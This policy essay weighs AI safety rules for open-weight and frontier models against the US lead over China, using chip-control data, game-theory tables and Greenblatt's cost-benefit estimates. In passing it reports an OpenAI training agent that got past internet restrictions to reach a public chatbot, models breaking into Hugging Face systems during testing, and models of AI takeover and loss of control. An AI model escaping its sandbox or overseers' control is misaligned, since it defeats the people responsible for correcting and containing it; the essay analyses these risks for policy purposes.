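Alexander's other main point is that selling chips to China would shrink America's lead far more than any safety rule under discussion. He cites Institute for Progress projections of the computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China with no smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling at the usual rate. If Washington also allowed the chip sales it was then considering, the ratio would fall to about two.

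On the sixfold estimate, a fall in the ratio from ten to two is worth about 11 months of progress, about 80 times more than the four days the 2% overhead is worth. Alexander accuses Sacks in particular of opposing safety rules in the name of the race while working to loosen chip controls. Defenders of chip sales to China say that it will build its own chip industry faster if it cannot buy American chips. Alexander replies that China will build one anyway because it doesn't want to depend on anyone.

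Even if Sacks is inconsistent, safety rules could still do harm. But a government worried about its lead could gain more by enforcing chip controls than it would lose from several safety laws. Alexander reports that the bureau responsible for stopping chip smuggling has about $50 million a year for that work.

He wrote before Kimi K3, which weakens one of his premises. He assumed that an advantage in computing power turns into an advantage in models, and that a tenfold advantage was worth one or two years. The sixfold estimate is consistent with this, putting a tenfold advantage at about 15 months. But most measurements of the actual gap, discussed earlier, give between four and eight months. Under the sixfold estimate, an advantage of only about 2.4 times would produce a six-month gap.

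Several things could explain the difference. Chinese laboratories may use their chips more efficiently, train on American models' answers, or rent more computing power abroad than the national totals include. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, and the rest are split among several competing laboratories. Kimi K3's test scores don't show which explanation is right, because they don't measure how much computing power Moonshot used.

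Whatever the explanation, the American lead is smaller than Alexander thought. Testing and disclosure rules would still cause the same four-day delay, which is about 1% of a 15-month lead and 2% of a six-month one, so his conclusion about them still holds after Kimi K3. But a three-month delay would use up half of a six-month lead, compared with a fifth of a 15-month one. Alexander accepts that fear of China would be a relevant objection if safety rules ever became strong enough to slow American AI substantially at a time when China no longer lacked chips.

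### Filtering training data and blocking answers

Developers can also remove dangerous biology from the text they use to train a model. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation, or about two days of lead on the sixfold estimate. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats. This makes filtering unusually promising for open-weight models, because someone who has the weights can remove refusals much more easily.

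The models in that study had 6.9 billion parameters, against Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, and larger models may behave differently. The study's models could also still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, discuss a related method that erases risky knowledge after training, and note critics' objections that such methods weaken useful abilities or fail against people who try to get around them.

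Filtering training data could reduce the American lead in biology somewhat, even while hardly affecting it elsewhere. A model that knows little virology is less useful to someone developing a vaccine, and a Chinese company that does not filter could win that customer. An American developer could avoid most of this loss by keeping an unfiltered model on its own computers and giving vetted scientists access to it.

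Classifiers, which block dangerous answers from models that companies host themselves, would cause the next-longest delay. Amodei's figure of close to 5% is a share of the cost of answering users, not of training. If a company uses half of its chips to answer users, a classifier that takes 5% of that half uses 2.5% of the company's computing power, which amounts to a delay of about five days. Adding filtering and Alexander's 2% for testing brings the delay to about 11 days, or 6% of a six-month lead.

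That is a real burden, and a company whose rivals do not bear it has a reason to complain. But the complaint is about American competitors at least as much as about China, and a rule covering all of them would address it. Friction might double or triple the 11 days of lost lead, but the loss would still be smaller than the disagreement among analysts about how long the lead is. The leadership argument is therefore a weak objection to all three measures.

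### Power to block a release

In June 2026 Amodei called for unsafe releases to be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Sacks later mocked the idea as a "DMV for AI".

The framework that Anthropic published that month is less drastic than either phrase suggests. It sets out options for legislators, and in the main one an agency reads the reports that companies and evaluators have to produce anyway. It could act in four situations:

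1. The company has not completed or published the required reports.
2. The evaluator was not independent or not qualified.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the company from releasing more models until it fixed the fault, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could make the agency go to court for these remedies, forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk, and require it to treat equally capable models alike.

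Under this version, a company that had published its reports and satisfied its evaluator could release a model without asking permission, so there would be no queue. Sacks's objection is still reasonable, because Congress might pass something stricter. Amodei cites aircraft and drug certification as models, and both involve waiting for approval. Anthropic also proposes no time limit for the agency's review, and a dispute over the fourth situation could last for months.

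How much lead a developer loses to a review depends on whether it can start its next model in the meantime. Suppose each model takes three months to build and another three to review. If the developer can start the next model during the review, every release comes three months late, but the delay doesn't grow. If it has to stop, it builds two models a year instead of four and loses six months of progress in the first year, enough to erase a six-month lead.

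A three-month delay to a model's release would also do little to help China gain a decisive advantage. The developer can usually keep using the model for research while officials review it, and the armed forces might be able to use it too. The delay would do more to help Chinese companies win customers, who might find that the best model they could buy in the meantime was Chinese.

The American government has already blocked a release without any such law. On 12 June 2026 it banned foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone a day later. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department partly eased the order on 26 June and lifted it less than three weeks after imposing it. For customers, the interruption was about as long as the delay from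 a 10% overhead, though Anthropic's researchers did not have to stop work.

Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Washington has shown it can stop a model but has not settled who should make that decision or what evidence it should require. Laboratories also go through a voluntary federal review whose details are not public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company planning a release may lose more time to unpredictable orders than to a known procedure.

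I think the leadership argument is a serious objection to requiring approval for every powerful model with no deadline for officials, but a much weaker objection to letting an agency stop the rare model that fails an independent test. A deadline would address much of the objection. If a company could go ahead unless the agency went to court within 14 days, the usual delay would be at most two weeks.

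### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in 2026, because of cyber risks rather than biological ones, and these pauses provide actual delays to compare with the estimates. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the newest models it planned to release. During testing, its models had broken into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might be capable of critical cyberattacks.

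The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and about five days later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The company's November report, *Managing frontier AI risk*, says the pause ended on 1 October.

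The two pauses add up to about 20 days, roughly the delay from a permanent 10% overhead. Yet by December no Chinese model had clearly taken the overall lead. This is only modest evidence that such delays are tolerable, because the lost time may show up in models that OpenAI has yet to release. The loss could also be smaller than 20 days, because smaller training runs continued in August, or larger, because the largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause.

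A pause at one company also sets the country back less than it sets back the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. The American lead depends on whichever laboratory is ahead, so others can preserve it while one stops. They could not do so if a law made every laboratory stop at once.

OpenAI's experience supports Krishnan's point about friction. Its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and the company also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from rebuilding its systems. Staff had to decide one by one which jobs could safely restart, and many jobs were still waiting in August. But the experience also supports Alexander, because OpenAI made these changes in a hurry after an accident, and stronger barriers beforehand might have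 caused less delay.

Asked about slowing down, Trump said that America would not be "putting on brakes" and that critics wanted to stop its progress "because we're leading China by a lot", as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. If he is right about the size of the lead, a few weeks of delay would matter less. The leadership argument is stronger if the lead is only six to nine months, as Sacks says.

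### Banning open weights above a threshold

A ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models would not shorten the US lead, by the method used above. Developers of closed models would work as before, and Chinese laboratories could no longer download the best American open models. People who mainly fear that China will gain a decisive advantage therefore have a reason to welcome the ban.

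Biological safeguards would reduce the American share of the market for open models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe how OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models in July 2025 for more safety tests. The company trained a copy to do harmful things, decided that the models were not substantially more dangerous than others already available, and published them. Within weeks the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without comparable tests. If an American law had banned gpt-oss, developers who wanted to download a model of that quality could soon have chosen a Chinese one.

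Nobody seems to have estimated how many developers would switch, or how much influence America would lose as a result. The strongest open models are already Chinese, so a ban would hurt America's chance of catching up more than its current position. People who fear a world that runs on Chinese models care most about that chance, and the leadership argument is strongest on this point. Whether a ban would prevent enough harm to justify the loss depends partly on what the Chinese models can do.

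The loss of lead would also grow over time if the threshold stayed fixed. On the sixfold estimate, an ability that takes a billion dollars of computing power to produce this year would take about 170 million next year and 30 million the year after. Krishnan worries about rules that expand, and a ban that at first covered a few giant models would soon cover those of small companies and universities, without any legislator voting to extend it.

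Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose graded standards in place of a ban. Conditions would become stricter as models became more capable, and the most dangerous weights might go only to verified users. Most models would be delayed rather than banned, as gpt-oss was while OpenAI tested it. A short delay does little harm in a market where developers can change models when a better one appears.

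## Does American restraint achieve anything if Chinese labs release their models anyway?

An American law can stop American companies, but not Chinese ones, from publishing their models' weights. Many opponents of limits therefore argue from replaceability, meaning how well a similar model from someone else could replace a withheld one. If an attacker can download an equally good Chinese model, they say, withholding the American one does nothing to prevent a pandemic, and American companies still lose users and influence.

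Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in Hall (2026), *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, that once capable models are free to download, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep similar abilities from malicious people elsewhere. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, acknowledged this problem well before Kimi K3 appeared. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* gives biological weapons as a reason to restrict model weights, but warns that if other capable countries do not follow, "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy".

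The argument can be put as a formula:

fall in risk from withholding a model = risk it would add if it had no substitute × (1 − replaceability)

Replaceability is 0 if attackers have no substitute for a model and 1 if they have a perfect one. The savings in the earlier table were calculated assuming that a limit on open weights removes a tenth of the risk that AI adds. That would be right if American open models were the source of all the added risk and were 90% replaceable.

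How much American restraint achieves depends on which model it covers. Beam did slightly worse on the virology test than the Chinese GLM-5.2, which was already public, so withholding Beam would have removed only one of several equivalent choices. The strongest closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have no Chinese equal, so publishing their weights would give attackers something new. But no leading American company seems to want to do that. Even Meta, long the strongest advocate of open weights, kept a recent flagship closed, according to *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, the introduction to a policy framework on uncensorable.ai. A ban on publishing anything better than the best Chinese open model would therefore have little downside or benefit at present, but it would start to matter if one of those companies decided to publish its best model.

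### The same argument against American openness

Defenders of open weights say that hospitals, scientists and security researchers need models they can run and alter themselves. But if Chinese models are good substitutes for an attacker, they are good substitutes for these users too. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer, Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hall also cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight, so the world evidently does not depend on American companies for such models.

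Even if a Chinese model can replace an American one, the choice between them can still affect each country's influence. A Chinese model may serve a Brazilian hospital as well as an American one, but it may also lead the hospital to buy Chinese cloud services. Chinmayi Sharma compares this with the way Huawei sold telecoms networks, arguing that Chinese firms give the weights away and sell the products around them, so that customers come to depend on those firms (Sharma (2026), *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Hedlin's case for subsidising American open models is partly about this kind of influence, so it can survive the objection that Chinese models are available anyway.

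An advocate of openness therefore can't claim that releasing a particular model would add little danger and also bring large benefits. If the model is no better than what China already publishes, its release adds little danger, but few people will be able to do anything they couldn't do before. If it is much better, its release helps both doctors and attackers.

### What a few months are worth

When an American company finishes training a frontier model, there is not yet a Chinese substitute for it. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyberattack capability. Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for biology.

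Suppose that publishing the weights of a new American model would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic, and that a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model six months later. Withholding the American weights would then avoid 0.05 percentage points of risk. That is worth $3.5 billion if the epidemic would kill 1.4 million people, and $75 billion if it would kill 30 million. The benefit continues after the Chinese release if American companies keep building better models and withholding them, because the best model an attacker can download stays six months behind theirs.

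How much those months help depends on what defenders do with them. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, it gave access only to selected American organisations. Early access like this lets defenders find weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. In biology, six months would be long enough for DNA suppliers to test their screening against a new model and fix any gaps, but far too short to stockpile a new vaccine.

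The delay would be longer if Chinese companies depend on American models, which is why tilmanr and Schaeffer's distinction between copied and home-grown ability matters. A Chinese laboratory that trains on Claude's answers can't learn the virology that Claude's classifiers block, so American safeguards would partly carry over into the Chinese model. An American slowdown would also slow the laboratories that copy. Neither effect would apply to a laboratory that trains on published virology papers and does its own engineering. Test scores can't show which kind of laboratory is more common, as the earlier section on the lead explained.

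### Will China go on publishing?

The replaceability argument fails altogether for future models if China stops releasing them. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers concluded that China had committed to open weights regardless of the risks.

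Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, thinks they read one line of Xi's speech and ignored the rest (Webster (2026), *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). The first of Xi's four views on AI favoured openness, but the second called for risk awareness, security and "controllability", and the speech ended by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase about open source also dates from a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. Chinese leaders routinely insist on development and security together, and Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them in AI.

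He adds that the government could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights, so officials must have judged that Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 did not pose an unacceptable risk. China also had a lot to gain from open releases, which win its companies users, investors and staff, and suit those that lack the chips to serve many customers themselves. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* puts the four largest American technology companies' AI spending in 2025 at 350 billion dollars or more, against less than 40 billion for their Chinese counterparts. Publishing weights partly makes up for this gap, because developers around the world then improve the models for free.

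Analysts disagree about what might lead Beijing to restrict open models. Uncensorable.ai points out a contradiction in China's position, since the government with the world's most sophisticated internet censorship is also the leading distributor of models that get around it. Webster doubts that this will lead to a clampdown, because dissidents would struggle to use the most capable models unnoticed. Chinese internet users have to verify their identity, the state watches the large platforms, and those models can need millions of dollars of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told the South China Morning Post that as open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Mythos, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release (Shen (2026), *China weighs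 open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*).

Beijing has since proposed export controls that would make such a decision easier to enforce. The commerce ministry's draft, proposed on 16 October, covers 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

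The exemption protects Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. But if the final rules require a simplified licence for each new open-weight release of a listed technology, a laboratory with a dangerous model will have to apply for one, and officials will be able to refuse it. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

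In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The warning is about AI escaping control, not people using AI to make pathogens. A government worried only about losing control of AI might let labs keep releasing models that help people make pathogens.

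The speech, the draft and the essay make Chinese limits on releasing the most capable weights more likely than they were a year ago. But they are weak evidence that any limit is near, because no Chinese agency is known to have blocked a release on safety grounds. Replaceability will stay high for models at Kimi K3's level whatever Beijing does, because copies of the weights are already in circulation.

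### What Washington could do about foreign weights

If Chinese open-weight models are the main problem, the United States could try to act on them directly. The uncensorable.ai framework sorts the options into four levels. The first three would apply only if the government concluded, for example after standard tests of dangerous abilities, that open-weight models pose an unacceptable risk. The author hopes better safeguards for open models will make all of this unnecessary.

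Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists measures that officials and commentators suggested after Kimi K3 appeared. The president could declare a national emergency and restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese models. The government could ban them from its own systems, require companies to disclose that they use them, or have regulators send warning letters. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the officials who wanted restrictions were retaliating for alleged copying of American models, so the proposals were not designed to prevent pandemics.

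A ban on commercial use of Chinese models would be a poor safeguard against a biological attack, because it binds companies that obey the law and someone planning mass murder can ignore it. It would also take the models away from defenders. Contributors to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, oppose an outright ban because Chinese models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful in cybersecurity. Anthropic, which some people accused of wanting a ban, says it has never advocated one and describes open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good.

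Washington could also press hosting websites to remove the most dangerous models. Removing a model from Hugging Face, an American company, would put off casual users, but a determined attacker would look for a copy elsewhere. Jack Goldsmith of the University of Technology Sydney points out that open-source developers work largely under pseudonyms, across a network too vast for any government to search completely (Goldsmith, *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*).

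Export controls have the same weakness once a model is public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. His first example is the June order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic obeyed by switching both models off for everyone, because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. The order worked within a day because Anthropic controlled every copy, whereas nobody could switch off every copy of Kimi K3.

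Washington has more leverage before a Chinese model exists. It can limit the chips Chinese companies buy, the computing power they rent abroad and their access to American models' answers. The November rule on rented computing power may already have delayed Z.AI's next flagship, as the section on the lead described. Unlike limits on American weights, these controls delay the Chinese substitute and so lengthen the period in which American restraint makes a difference. They also help protect the American lead, so a government that feared both catastrophes could adopt them without choosing which one to guard against.

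Chip controls do nothing about models that are already public, and they may encourage more releases, because a company with too few chips to serve its users has a reason to let them run the model themselves. According to a commentary in Just Security, controls buy time but don't decide who finally leads, because open releases spread new techniques to developers worldwide.

Heavy-handed controls on closed models can push customers towards open ones. After the June order, the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open weights so that they could control their own fate. Lawfare's contributors think the loss of trust will outlast the order. Since the strongest open weights are Chinese, a customer who follows Palantir's advice may well end up with a Chinese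 model.

The First Amendment may also limit American restrictions on releasing weights. Some commenters on the NTIA's review argued that publishing weights is protected speech. Courts have treated some software code that way, but it is unclear whether weights qualify. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech in case they do.

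### Two unlocked doors

Chinese developers can use the replaceability argument too. A Beijing company can say that withholding its weights would achieve nothing because Americans publish similar ones. If a building has two unlocked doors, a thief can get in until both are locked. American restraint is therefore worth most if China restrains itself as well.

China has its own reasons for restraint. A pandemic would not stop at its border, and if deaths fell in proportion to population, about four Chinese people would die for every American. Leadership, by contrast, is relative, so one country can lead only if the other follows. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps show how these two facts interact.

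Suppose each country either restricts its weights or publishes them. If either one publishes, attackers get the model, and the risk costs each country h. A country that publishes alone gains influence worth g, and the other loses the same amount. If both publish or both restrict, neither gains influence. The United States then faces these results:

| | China restricts | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
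| **United States restricts** | 0 | −h − g |
| **United States publishes** | g − h | −h |

If China releases its models, the United States does better to release its own, because it faces the biological risk either way and releasing at least preserves its influence (the replaceability argument). If China restricts its models, the answer depends on whether the risk added by an American release outweighs the influence it would preserve.

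When influence is worth more than the pandemic risk (g greater than h), publishing is better for the United States whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both publish and end up with −h, although both would have had 0 if neither had published. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't help because each side gains by breaking its own.

When the risk is worth more than the influence (h greater than g), the United States does best to restrict as long as China does. The game is then one of trust. Mutual restraint is stable once both sides expect it, but mutual publication is also stable, because neither wants to restrict alone. How confident does Washington have to be that China will restrict? If the probability is p, restricting is the better choice when

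p × h > g

So if the pandemic risk matters ten times as much as the influence, a 10% chance that China will also restrict is enough.

The answer can depend on whose deaths a government counts. Suppose public weights add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 1.4 million people, an expected loss of 7 billion dollars a year worldwide, and the influence is worth 1 billion. A government that counts everyone's deaths is in a trust game and should restrict if p is above 14%. If each government counts only its own citizens' deaths, the American share of the loss is about 4%, or 0.3 billion dollars, which is less than the influence is worth, so the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma. China's share is about 17%, or 1.2 billion, so China is narrowly in a trust game.

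The real situation is less symmetrical than the table. Openness may be worth more to China because it compensates for scarce chips, and that could outweigh China's larger share of the deaths. The table also treats p as fixed, whereas China might be more likely to follow if America went first. One reason not to count on this is that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after Nixon renounced America's.

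### A model of the race to superintelligence

Strategists have argued about the same two games in connection with a larger danger, that someone will build an AI which escapes human control. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) respond to critics who say no country would ever agree to stop. They consider superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work, and do not model pathogens or open weights.

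In their model, two states each decide whether to pause or to race. Pausing is completely safe but slow. Racing is faster, but if the racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control and ruins everybody. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Four variables then determine what each state should do:

- **The capability gap** is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
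- **The winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C)** is a multiple of the value of winning safely. If C is 2, catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good.
- **Technological uncertainty** covers doubt about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence. The greater it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

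A state's expected payoff is

chance of winning × [s − (1 − s)C] + chance of losing × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is the state's own safety level and r is its rival's. Either one is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

Comparing the payoffs gives four possible outcomes. In *Safe Harmony*, catastrophe would be so bad that each state pauses whatever the other does. In *Preemption*, both race because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe. In *Trust*, both would rather pause together than race together, but each will pause only if it expects the other to. In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

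The formulas in the appendix give the boundaries between these outcomes. For two equally matched states, they come to the following values of C:

| Setting | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (0.1) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage 0.7, low uncertainty (0.1) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty (0.2) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

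Restraint is easier when winning the AI race would bring a smaller or less certain advantage. This fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about decisive strategic advantage, though Dung is also one of the seven people who wrote this paper. Persuading Washington and Beijing that winning would bring a total and certain advantage makes it harder for them to agree to a pause.

American opponents of a pause fear subversion, in which the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses. Suppose the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both states pause, in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty and C equal to 2. If only the laggard races, its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, and racing is its better choice. The frontrunner still does better to keep pausing, because if it raced too, there would be a 15% chance of ruin whoever won. In this case the opponents are right that the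 laggard would not stop, but wrong that the frontrunner should therefore race.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, so a pause may be closer than people assume. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and President Biden's executive order of the same year. Much of this evidence concerns researchers and the public rather than the two leaders who would have to agree to a pause, and Trump has since revoked Biden's order. Two of the paper's contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simplified, with only two states that each choose once and put the same cost on a catastrophe.

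The thresholds don't carry over to pathogens, though the four outcomes are a useful guide. In the model, the catastrophe depends on how careful the winner was, so a reckless loser does no harm. With open weights, the less careful country sets the risk for everybody, even if it is behind. Also, 15% is far above the tenths of a percentage point that AI may add to the yearly risk of an epidemic.

### What Trump and Xi have settled

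A trust game gives both countries a reason to talk, and unofficial experts on both sides, who cannot commit their governments, have suggested starting with biology. In February 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association issued a *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*, which calls for cooperation to stop non-state actors from misusing modern biology. Tsinghua CISS, an international-security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls such misuse "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation". A speaker in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) said that both countries clearly worry about non-state actors having biological weapons.

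The two presidents met in Washington from 23 to 25 September. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round in November, and to set up a channel to communicate about AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The Chinese state agency's account does not mention biology. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs on any subject. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

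On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said that another meeting of the presidents in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

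Talks on these subjects are more likely to succeed if they stay narrow. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two governments share technical methods for a short list of dangers, including biological weapons, and negotiate over export controls separately. Otherwise a dispute over chips could end the talks on biological weapons. Goldsmith would add common standards for screening the commercial and research laboratories that make biological agents. Like DNA screening, these standards would not require either country to give up any of its lead.

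For open weights, the exchange on testing matters more than the incident channel, because an alert about a model people have already downloaded comes too late to withdraw it. If each government knew how the other tests models for biological dangers, and what result would stop a release, each could estimate p better.

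## What happens when both dangers are put into one calculation?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the fullest public attempt to weigh the biological danger of open-weight models against another catastrophe. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he estimates that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. He thinks publication would probably still do more good than harm.

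The other catastrophe in Greenblatt's calculation is AI takeover, not Chinese dominance. In a takeover, extremely powerful AI systems escape human control and perhaps kill most or all people. Greenblatt thinks open weights make this less likely because they let researchers outside the AI companies retrain a model, study its inner workings and run it without refusals, and because they show the public sooner what AI can do. A government deciding about open weights therefore has to consider at least three catastrophes.

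### Where the 100,000 deaths come from

Greenblatt compares a world that has these open-weight models with one in which nobody publishes any and the closed models have good safeguards. He takes Covid-19, which killed about 30 million people, as his typical pandemic, and thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of one by "somewhat more than 0.1%". But 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000 expected deaths a year, less than a third of his total of 100,000. Reaching that total would require an added chance of about 0.33% a year, or an average pandemic that kills 100 million people.

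The second possibility is closer to his reasoning, because he says much of the risk comes from rare, extreme events. If nine in ten such pandemics killed 30 million people and the tenth killed 730 million, the average would be 100 million. He also fears that a widely reported first attack could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States. He doesn't say how many deaths he adds for either reason, so most of the 100,000 depends on a judgement that readers can't check.

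The total is high but not unreasonable. GovAI's estimate of 12,000 extra deaths a year covers only lone attackers and very small groups. GovAI's 90% range for total deaths with AI's help is 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Its central figure rises to 50,000 if AI also helps attackers discover new viruses.

Greenblatt values each life at 1 million to 10 million dollars, so the deaths cost between 100 billion and 1 trillion dollars a year. To offset that, open weights would have to make the economy roughly 0.1% to 1% larger than it would be if companies released the same models without publishing their weights. He doubts that they would. If pandemics and economic benefits were all that mattered, he would consider publication harmful.

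### A third asymmetric-loss argument

Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, through takeover and other causes. That is about 1.6 billion expected deaths. He doesn't calculate how much open weights would have to reduce this number, but it is easy to do:

100,000 ÷ 1.6 billion = 1/16,000

If a year of open weights lowered those expected deaths by more than one part in 16,000, it would prevent more deaths than it caused. No experiment could detect such a small change. Greenblatt says the answer depends on difficult questions about how much the extra safety research and public awareness are worth, and he doesn't try to settle them.

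This argument has the same form as the other two, and the direction of the change is just as uncertain. Greenblatt himself notes that open weights could help outsiders make AI more capable as well as safer. If open weights raised expected deaths by one part in 16,000, the expected deaths from publishing would double to 200,000 a year.

A government could avoid part of this dilemma by pairing a limit on publishing weights with better model access for safety researchers. Greenblatt says the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower if AI companies provided that access. This approach would preserve much of the research without giving the weights to attackers.

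### Why he campaigns for neither side

Greenblatt won't campaign for publishing these models because many people would die and the benefit is uncertain. He calls publication "a large tax in blood". He also thinks a company would be acting aggressively if it published such a model without a decision by an impartial and legitimate body, such as a representative citizens' assembly.

Greenblatt also does not think that people who mainly fear a takeover should campaign against publication. From their point of view, publication probably does more good than harm, and they would lose political support by opposing open models, which are popular. Some of them want to oppose early releases anyway, to set a precedent for more dangerous models. Greenblatt thinks this would mean a big fight over a demand that its supporters don't fully believe in.

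He would rather press companies to keep their existing safety promises and be honest about what their models can do. He also wants them to filter virology out of the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk to a half or a third, and to campaign for DNA screening.

He expects open weights to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by a factor of about 1.5, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He thinks open weights would probably also become harmful once models can significantly speed up research on new biological weapons. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so his conclusion may not apply to the strongest ones today.

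### What his readers disputed

One commenter disputed the benefit, writing that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Small models will take longer to become dangerous, the commenter argued, so a limit on only the largest would preserve most of the research. Others replied that researchers do use fairly large models and will use larger ones as the tools improve. The commenter's objection is the most useful one because anyone could check it by counting how often each model appears in safety papers.

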